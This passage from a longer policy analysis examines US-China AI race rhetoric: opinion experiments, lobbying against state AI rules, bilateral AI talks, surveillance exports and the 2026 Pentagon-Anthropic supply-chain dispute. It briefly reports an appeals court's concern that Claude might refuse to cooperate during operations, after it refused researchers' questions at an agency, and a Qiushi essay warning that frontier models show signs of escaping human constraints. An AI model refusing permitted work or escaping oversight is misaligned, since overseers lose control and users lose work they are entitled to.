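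The model makes many unrealistic assumptions. One team builds one AI at one moment, and only that team's precautions matter. Every team is equally hostile, no regulator or customer intervenes, and precautions always slow development. Defenders of the commission dispute that last assumption because they think nobody will use AI that fails its tests. The assumption of a single winner also fits a race to superintelligence much better than the competition over ordinary AI that the commissioners described. The model shows how a race could make developers careless, but it is not evidence that a race has done so.

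*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which players act as governments and AI companies. Players usually portrayed the Chinese government as at least as serious about safety as the American one, and the companies as less responsible than either. In many games, good safety work still ended in failure because a country that was behind started a conflict to stop the leader from locking in its dominance. This is a problem for the argument that a big lead is safe, because followers in the mathematical model can only hurry, while real ones can also attack. The games are better evidence of what the players expect than of what governments would do.

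### What race messages do to voters and lawmakers

In June 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran the best-known experiment on this question, which the Center for the Governance of AI published (GovAI 2019). All 2,000 American adults in their survey read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" between the United States and China was beginning. A randomly chosen quarter read nothing else. Each of the others also read one of three messages. One quoted a leaked official memo about "China's 21st Century Manhattan Project". The other two warned that a race could lead to accidental war, one quoting Elon Musk and the other quoting Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of the world.

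Everyone then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI, even if that worsened the arms race, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some advantages. The table gives the percentage who agreed with each position.

| Additional message | Invest more in military AI | Cooperate with China |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4 | 48.5 |
| China's "Manhattan Project" | 47.8 | 45.9 |
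| Risk of war (Musk) | 46.1 | 50.3 |
| Risk of war and common humanity (Hawking) | 49.7 | 51.2 |

These effects are small. With about 500 people in each group, chance alone could easily produce a difference of several points. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* concludes that the messages "do little" to change people's preferences, except that the Musk message reduced agreement with military investment by 27 percent. That figure is the drop in the average score, from about 0.6 to 0.45 on a scale from −2 to 2. The share who agreed fell by only three percentage points, while the share who disagreed rose from 14 to 20 percent.

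The nationalist message had no clear effect, which gives the commission's defenders some support. But all four groups had read that an arms race was beginning, so the experiment cannot show how that statement affected them. Answers to the two questions were also almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.05). Like the commissioners, many people evidently saw no conflict between building up military AI and cooperating with China.

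For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023), Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank that emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices in late 2021, several months after the final report. Each office received a story, expert information or only basic facts about the think tank. The emails also stressed either technological competition or ethics. Compared with the basic email, stories increased engagement by 34 percent and expert information by 28 percent.

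Emails to legislators about competition and emails about ethics worked equally well with both parties. Schiff and Schiff's own account of the study, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), gives two examples of the stories, one about US–China competition and one about the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. The result counts against the idea that only China gets a politician's attention. But the study measured clicks and webinar attendance, not votes, and a legislator might click on a story about China out of alarm, curiosity or irritation.

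Later research has mostly measured people's preferences rather than how race language affects them. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people in seven countries chose between hypothetical sets of AI rules with randomly varied features. They generally preferred rules that put safety before innovation. The result in China pointed the same way but was not statistically significant.

American poll results depend heavily on the question asked. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports strong support for keeping an edge over China. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43 percent call it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. But when pollsters mention a trade-off, respondents tend to favor caution. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even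 If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that most of 2,702 registered voters wanted stricter rules even if China might take the lead as a result.

Pew Research Center found that Americans are three times as likely to say China is ahead in developing AI as to say the United States is, though many are unsure. Support for rules therefore doesn't come only from voters who think the United States is comfortably ahead. Polls mostly don't show the willingness to give up safety that we would expect if believing China is ahead had that effect.

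There is very little direct evidence that race talk makes engineers careless. In the most useful experiment, AI developers would decide whether to release a flawed model, and only half of them would be told that a Chinese company was close behind. Nobody appears to have run it. Commercial rivalry might make engineers careless even without race talk, since a company in San Francisco can also lose its customers to a competitor nearby.

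### China as an argument against rules

The evidence about politics is stronger. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which according to Transformer was the first American proposal to require safety testing of powerful models before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. His main stated objection was that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used for anything risky. This shows that opponents thought the China argument was worth paying for, but not that it decided the outcome.

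In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and supporters warned that without it the United States would lose the AI arms race to China, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran advertisements about the race, and its chief executive said a patchwork of state laws would let China surge ahead. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, which suggests that race talk has less power over Congress than some critics fear. That December Trump instead ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

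An executive order delayed in May 2026 is the clearest case, because Trump gave China as his reason for the delay. He called off the 21 May signing ceremony a few hours beforehand. He said the United States was leading China and he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*). The draft would have asked companies to voluntarily let the government examine their most capable models 14 to 90 days before release, according to press reports in Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026).

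Trump signed an order 12 days later, a delay that hardly mattered in itself. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, describes the order as asking companies for up to 30 days for review. If the reports about the draft were accurate, the longest review fell from 90 days to 30. Trump's worry about China probably contributed to the cut, though he also said extra oversight might block investment and jobs.

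Trump used the argument again in September, after Amodei called for the industry to slow down and several rival executives agreed. He replied that "whoever wins AI wins", and House Speaker Mike Johnson, who accepted the need for some guardrails, said that losing the American edge over China would threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). But Trump also dismissed the danger itself, calling the warnings "a hoax" and saying robots would not take over the world, according to Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026). That belief would give him no reason to slow down even if the US had no rival.

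In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that national security comes first, then asks whether the sacrifice would deliver it. It would do so only if a technological lead lasts, rules slow innovation considerably, and the speed gained is worth more to national security than the protection lost.

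On the first point, Abiri cites the gap between American and Chinese models, which shrank from nine to two percent in 13 months. Such percentages understate the gap, but a lead of six to eight months is still short, and if Congress repeals a law to protect that lead, replacing the law may take years. On the second point, Abiri says that clear rules reduce uncertainty for investors and that environmental standards helped create Tesla and BYD. Much of the research behind this concerns environmental regulation, and it is doubtful that the findings apply to AI.

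If mandatory tests delayed every American release by a month and changed nothing else, a seven-month American lead would shrink to six months. The loss might be smaller, because Chinese companies copy American methods and would have to wait longer to do so. A month could still matter a great deal for hacking tools. But this rough calculation suggests the general claim that any safety rule lets China win is wrong for the sort of rule SB 1047 proposed.

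Abiri's third point is the most persuasive. Weaker oversight would leave Americans more exposed to cyberattacks and disinformation soon, to biological weapons later, and eventually to AI that nobody can control. Foreign adversaries could exploit some of these weaknesses. A defender of the commission could agree with nearly all of this, since the commissioners also wanted more testing. The lobbyists repeated the commissioners' worry about China but mostly left out their advice about testing.

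### When rivalry has supported caution

Fear of a rival can also make a government more careful. The order that Trump delayed in May grew out of worry about how well Anthropic's Mythos model could find weaknesses in software, and its final version gave the National Security Agency a part in deciding which models to examine. An administration so hostile to regulation probably would not have accepted such reviews for the sake of consumer protection. The controls on Anthropic are a more extreme example. Garekar points out that the White House had to use export control law because the United States had no law on AI safety.

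The commissioners' calls for better testing were also part of their case for competing with China. Aschenbrenner wanted American laboratories protected against Chinese spies, which would also make it harder for criminals to steal a dangerous model.

However, making a model more secure does not necessarily make it safer. A model kept out of Chinese hands may still deceive its users or fail in a hospital. The June controls restricted who could use Anthropic's models but set no standard for how well the company had to test them. Rivalry therefore tends to produce caution about theft, hacking and foreign use, and much less about accidents and misuse at home.

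### How China has responded

If American race talk makes Chinese developers less careful too, the whole world suffers the consequences. Jinghan Zeng's research on how Beijing uses security language about AI at home suggests one way this could happen. That language draws on an old fear that China will again fall behind in technology, as it did in earlier industrial revolutions. American warnings about China can make that fear more convincing, and Chinese warnings about America can help officials in Washington make their case. The securitization is then mutual, since each government can quote the other's warnings instead of inventing a threat.

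There is little evidence that race talk has made China less careful. The complaint that Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan hurt Chinese advocates of guardrails came from a single participant in Shanghai. In the official response, three days after the plan came out, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and proposed a global organization for cooperation on AI. Transformer adds that China's main economic planning agency compares AI to the steam engine and electricity, which is not how a government talks about a weapon it must get first.

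Official Chinese language about danger has become stronger since then. In November 2026 an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Party officials no longer treat the subject as an American obsession. On 13 November Foreign Minister Wang Yi told American visitors in Beijing that he opposed stretching the concept of security too far in US–China relations, according to Minh Phương (2026), in *Trung Quốc*.

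Such statements warrant caution. A country that is behind has an obvious interest in asking the leader to slow down, and in the race model it loses nothing by asking. What Chinese companies do before releasing a model would be much better evidence than essays and speeches. Still, the party's theory journal probably would not have published a warning about extinction if the fear of losing had overwhelmed concern about safety in Beijing.

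Race talk also hurts AI safety advocates in the United States. When Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel with two Chinese scientists in 2026 to call for cooperation on AI rules, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". The head of the American Edge Project said that lawmakers who wanted more regulation were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard. Transformer reports all three remarks. In both countries, opponents of AI rules can accuse supporters of helping the enemy. Such accusations may well do more harm than any direct effect of race talk on engineers, and that harm would be hard to detect in a survey.

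### The talks from 2024 to 2026

Within months, Bessent was leading talks with China on AI safety. The two governments had held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is close to the pledge the commissioners had wanted. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep such a pledge. They cite the Soviet "dead hand", a system for automating a nuclear launch, as a reminder that a country that feels weak may be tempted to automate.

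Official contact then stopped for about two years, but researchers kept meeting. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes a March 2026 meeting where members of the Safe AI Forum, an American group, and Chinese scholars at Fudan University compared rules for frontier models. The two governments were not coordinating on rules, standards or enforcement at the time.

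Trump and Xi restarted the official talks in 2026. In September, Chinese and American negotiators discussed AI for the first time as part of their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That month Trump and Xi agreed at the White House to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents, though Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead, as HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent called the effort a new dialogue on superintelligence. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

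The commissioners proposed talks that would have kept security separate from other disputes. These talks instead began inside trade negotiations, under the Treasury, where a quarrel over tariffs could easily interrupt them. They are more ambitious in one respect, because they cover the testing of frontier models and superintelligence. In describing them, Bessent didn't mention the rules for autonomous ships and aircraft that the commissioners hoped for.

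Events in the autumn of 2026 don't fully support either side of the argument about race talk. The president who said that whoever wins AI wins agreed to a warning channel with his main rival a few weeks later, so race talk clearly doesn't rule out cooperation. But he agreed to share information about accidents while resisting rules that might prevent them. Race talk seems to limit which subjects governments will negotiate more than it limits their willingness to meet.

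The warning channel will be hard to use for a similar reason. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that the two governments have not said publicly who will staff the channel or what happens after an alert. A government that reports a serious incident admits that one of its models has failed, and perhaps reveals how capable that model is. An official who believes the lead is narrow and the rival hostile will be tempted to wait until the engineers are sure, and by then the warning may come too late.

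## Is AI a contest between democracy and authoritarianism?

The commissioners called the AI competition between the United States and China a "values competition". The phrase combines three claims: authoritarian governments use AI for repression, China spreads this use abroad, and American leadership in AI protects democracy. Someone who accepts that China uses AI for repression may still doubt that it spreads this use abroad, or that American leadership protects democracy.

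### AI and repression in China

The commissioners' main example was the surveillance of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in Xinjiang. The advocacy group Campaign for Uyghurs (2026) says that by 2017 China had detained more than 1 million Uyghurs in camps where they had to study Chinese and consume Communist Party propaganda. China says it closed its re-education centers in 2019, but the group says the repression has continued in a new form. *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports* (Greitens, 2020) cites research on a "dystopian surveillance state" inside China, especially in Xinjiang.

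The number of detainees in Xinjiang is evidence of repression, but it doesn't show how much AI contributed. Governments filled camps using informers and paper lists long before computers existed, and the camps in Xinjiang might have been just as large without facial recognition.

Economists have produced better evidence about AI itself. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) used facial recognition in China to test whether AI and autocratic rule strengthen each other. They compared 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020 with nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog. After unrest, local governments bought more facial recognition, and these purchases reduced later unrest. The companies that won the contracts then innovated more, for commercial customers as well as for the government. Beraja and colleagues conclude that AI may entrench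 the regime while the regime's spending on political control stimulates new AI.

The figures on unrest come from a database built from news reports, which is a weakness in a country that censors the news. If officials who buy cameras also suppress stories about protests, part of the measured fall in unrest is only a fall in reporting. The data also end before today's AI models arrived. Still, these findings are the strongest evidence for Allison and Schmidt's view that AI particularly helps autocracies.

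The finding about innovation also links repression to the competition with the United States. NSCAI's *Chinese Tech Landscape Overview* (2019), a slide presentation from the commission's files, had made a similar argument. It called surveillance one of the "first-and-best customers" for AI, because government contracts pay the initial cost of developing software that companies can then adapt cheaply for other uses. But a democratic government that bought a lot of AI for its hospitals would also pay that cost. An autocracy's special advantage is more likely to be data. The slides mention a national database that purportedly held more than a billion faces, which a private company could hardly have put together.

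### Who sells surveillance to whom

The commissioners took their figure on surveillance in democracies from Feldstein, whose 2019 index covers 176 countries. At least 75 of them, including the United States and France, used AI for surveillance, according to Biometric Update. Facial recognition was used in 64 countries, "smart city" systems in 56 and smart policing in 52. Chinese companies supplied 63 countries, and Huawei alone supplied 50. Other major suppliers included Japan's NEC and the American companies IBM, Palantir and Cisco, according to Business Recorder. Governments could therefore often buy surveillance technology from companies in democracies instead of Chinese ones.

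The index counts countries, so a country with a single pilot project counts as much as one with cameras on every street. It also does not distinguish lawful from unlawful use, so a country is listed whether its police look for stolen cars or follow dissidents.

Feldstein relied on public sources, and the Carnegie Endowment (2019) warns that Huawei may have a reason to advertise its surveillance products while other companies hide theirs, which would make China's market share look too large. *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper*, from the video surveillance trade publication IPVM, says the index understates how much more China uses AI surveillance than Western democracies do, and often lists the wrong companies as a country's key suppliers. Feldstein revised parts of the index in response. It is good evidence that AI surveillance had spread to many kinds of government, but much weaker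 evidence of which governments used it most.

Sales of surveillance technology alone do not show that China exports authoritarianism. Greitens lists reports of Chinese surveillance technology in Venezuela, Ecuador, Zimbabwe and Uganda, and considers the buyers' demand a central part of the problem. According to the 2019 slides, Chinese technology companies have commercial reasons to expand abroad: a saturated home market, cutthroat competition and the risk of depending on one unpredictable regulator. But companies that only want profit can still strengthen a dictator. The slides report that the Chinese company CloudWalk was helping to build a national facial database in Zimbabwe, and they predict that China could write many of the international norms for using AI.

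To test the claim, researchers would need to compare countries that bought Chinese systems with similar countries that did not, and see whether the buyers later jailed more critics. They would also need to know whether Chinese systems did more harm than Japanese or American ones. Feldstein's index does not allow either comparison. A later essay, *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2022), warns that unregulated AI surveillance could widen gaps in the rule of law at a time when many democracies are weakening. This warning supports the commissioners' more cautious statement that such systems could "tip the scales" in some countries, and it is also a reason to worry about American exports.

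### Naomi Klein and the 2019 slides

The commission's critics have used the slides as evidence that its talk of democracy was insincere. The Electronic Privacy Information Center obtained them with a freedom of information request, and Naomi Klein, a critic of corporate power, discussed them in *Screen New Deal* (The Intercept, 2020). Klein argued that Schmidt was using fear of China, and then the pandemic, to win public money and looser privacy rules for technology companies. In her view, democracy was "the single greatest obstacle" to his plans because voters and technology workers kept getting in the way.

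Some of the slides support her. One says that "mass surveillance is a killer application for deep learning". Another predicts that China will be first to use AI widely in medical diagnosis, because its companies can clear regulatory barriers quickly while American projects are "mired in" privacy rules and drug-agency approval. A reader intent on beating China could easily conclude that American privacy law is a handicap.

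However, none of the slides proposes mass surveillance for the United States. In the technology business, a "killer application" is a use that makes a technology sell, so the phrase describes a market without praising it. One slide asks how China's systems for rating citizens could become "draconian". Several correct exaggerated Western stories about those systems, explaining, for example, that China's notorious blacklist is for people who disobey court orders and that officials, not algorithms, decide who goes on it. Another slide calls for the United States and China to agree on norms for AI, including autonomous weapons. The presentation gives three main reasons why China adopts technology faster. Klein wrote that it credited China's edge to surveillance partnerships more than to any other factor, but two of the three reasons are China's huge consumer market and its lack of older systems,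 such as credit cards, that new ones would have to displace.

It is also unclear whose views the slides express. They name no author, and in places "we" seems to mean Google. One slide says that "we" should plan for a Chinese request to hand over the technology behind TPUs, which are Google's own AI chips. Another expresses concern about customers who "never touch Google". The slides are therefore poor evidence of what the commissioners believed, and in 2021 the commissioners asked for stronger privacy protections. They are better evidence for the argument from interest, because a commission whose chair used to run Google apparently learned about China partly from material written for Google.

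### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The claim that American leadership protects democracy faced a more direct test in 2026, when the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over limits on military AI. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, lists the undisputed facts. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and the company's terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

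On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened to designate it a supply chain risk if it refused, a label for suppliers that might expose the government to spying or sabotage. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with it, even if unrelated to the military. The formal designation followed in early March.

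Amodei gave a different reason for each limit. He thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency that lawfully acquired records on millions of people once lacked the staff to read them all, but an AI model could do so in days and write a profile of each person. Jon Penney and Bruce Schneier warn in Citizen Lab's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* (2026) that the chilling effect of such surveillance could undermine the foundations of a democracy.

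The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in either of the uses Anthropic feared: mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The Pentagon objected to a supplier having a veto. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that the armed forces face uncertainty in operations if a vendor they depend on keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. There is also a good democratic argument for the Pentagon's position, since Americans cannot vote out the head of Anthropic as they can a president.

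That argument is only as strong as the law, because "all lawful uses" includes everything Congress has failed to prohibit. Guariglia (2026), in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, thinks Congress should set the limits of surveillance, rather than the military or a company in private contract talks. Guariglia works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that filed briefs supporting Anthropic, but this proposal would reduce Anthropic's power as well as the Pentagon's.

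Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. The courts reached opposite results.

| | Federal district court in California, 27 August | Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose a supply chain risk under the law | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the government acted, according to the court | To punish Anthropic for criticizing it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
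| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum. Its central claim, which the government later abandoned, was that Anthropic had backdoor access to models the military was using. Lin also pointed out that Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security only days before he called it a threat. Her ruling made an earlier injunction permanent, according to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026).

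The appeals court had already refused to suspend the other designation in April, saying it would not lightly override the Pentagon during an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September the majority held that a supplier can be a risk without intending harm, while the dissenting judge would have required malicious intent. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges found it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation, partly because it had refused researchers' questions at one government agency. Lin had described what appears to be the same episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and gave it little weight because the agency was using the ordinary commercial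 model. The majority distinguished Lin's ruling without rejecting it, because her case concerned a narrower law, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely, because the court had reversed rulings that had favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

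The dispute is weak evidence that talk of a contest with China excuses abuses at home, since the government's case in court was mainly about trust and reliability. It is better evidence that an American lead doesn't guarantee democratic limits on AI, because the US government punished one of the country's leading AI companies after it insisted on two such limits.

A defender of the commission can answer that no Chinese company could have sued the People's Liberation Army and won in even one court. That difference is real and important, but it comes from independent judges and the First Amendment, which Americans would still have if the United States came second in AI. American leadership in AI would protect those institutions only if a Chinese lead threatened them. The commissioners' best argument for such a threat was about China's leverage over networks and platforms.

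### Countries that deal with both sides

The division into two blocs describes countries that buy from both least well. In 2019, Chinese companies supplied AI surveillance equipment to 63 countries, 27 of which had not joined the Belt and Road Initiative, China's program of building infrastructure abroad. Buying the equipment is therefore a poor sign of political loyalty.

Malaysia's capital, Kuala Lumpur, was testing Alibaba's traffic management system, which had purportedly halved ambulance arrival times in test areas in China. A mayor could want that system without having any opinion of the Communist Party. Indonesia temporarily banned the Chinese app TikTok over its content, which suggests that a country can use Chinese technology and still impose its own rules. Investment also crosses the supposed divide between democracies and authoritarian states. According to the slides, Apple and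 Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy, both invested in a fund run by SoftBank, a Japanese company that had invested in Chinese technology giants and in Nvidia.

Countries that buy AI systems from abroad can gain from the rivalry, because American and Chinese suppliers competing for a contract may offer better terms. They lose that benefit if Washington or Beijing demands that they choose a side. Diane Coyle made a similar complaint about the race metaphor. The United States also runs a risk if its officials object to a Chinese camera system but not to the same system from an American company. Other governments will reasonably conclude that Washington cares more about who sells surveillance than about how the police use it.

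Framing the competition as a contest of values also makes cooperation with China harder to defend at home, as Senator Sanders found when conservatives attacked his panel, which included Chinese scientists. But cooperation is still possible, since the United States negotiated arms control with the Soviet Union while condemning its political system. One of the 2019 slides quotes Henry Kissinger's regret that there was "no way of talking about this with AI".

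Defenders reply that democracies need a coalition because one country's restraint achieves little. If Washington stopped American companies from selling facial recognition to an abusive police force, the police could buy it from NEC, a Japanese company. But an agreement between the United States and Japan alone could have covered much of the market, because the major suppliers outside China were in those two countries. Buyers would then have had to accept the agreement's conditions or rely on China. If enough rich countries joined, Chinese companies might also adopt the standards in order to sell in those countries.

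This is the best argument for dividing the world roughly as the commissioners did. It holds only if the coalition's members apply the standards to themselves and turn down profitable sales to friendly autocrats. Otherwise the coalition mainly protects their market share. A coalition could also judge countries by how they use AI, whatever their form of government. It could then admit a country such as Singapore if that country's rules were good enough, and object when an elected government misused AI.

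### From "democratic values" to "global dominance"

In 2021 the commissioners devoted a chapter to upholding democratic values, and Biden's 2024 memorandum still warned that losing the lead would damage democratic norms. Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan opens with a race for "global dominance". Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum on AI has a section on responsible AI subtitled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The change shows that a government can keep describing AI as a race while dropping most of the language about values. But these are only a few documents, and the change may be due more to Trump than to the idea of a race.

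Most of the policies could be justified without describing AI as a contest between democracy and authoritarianism. Fear of a hostile military power is enough to justify research money, faster adoption of AI by the armed forces and visas for skilled immigrants. The Commerce Department included human rights among its grounds for the 2022 chip controls, but the military grounds would have been enough.

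The values claim mattered for two of the commissioners' proposals. It gave other democracies a reason to prefer an American lead to a Chinese one, and so to join a coalition. It also gave Americans a reason, which a government seeking dominance for its own sake would lack, to limit their own government's use of AI, since a country that competes in the name of liberty has to protect it at home. Amodei used the commissioners' argument the day before Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, writing that in a few cases AI can "undermine, rather than defend, democratic values".
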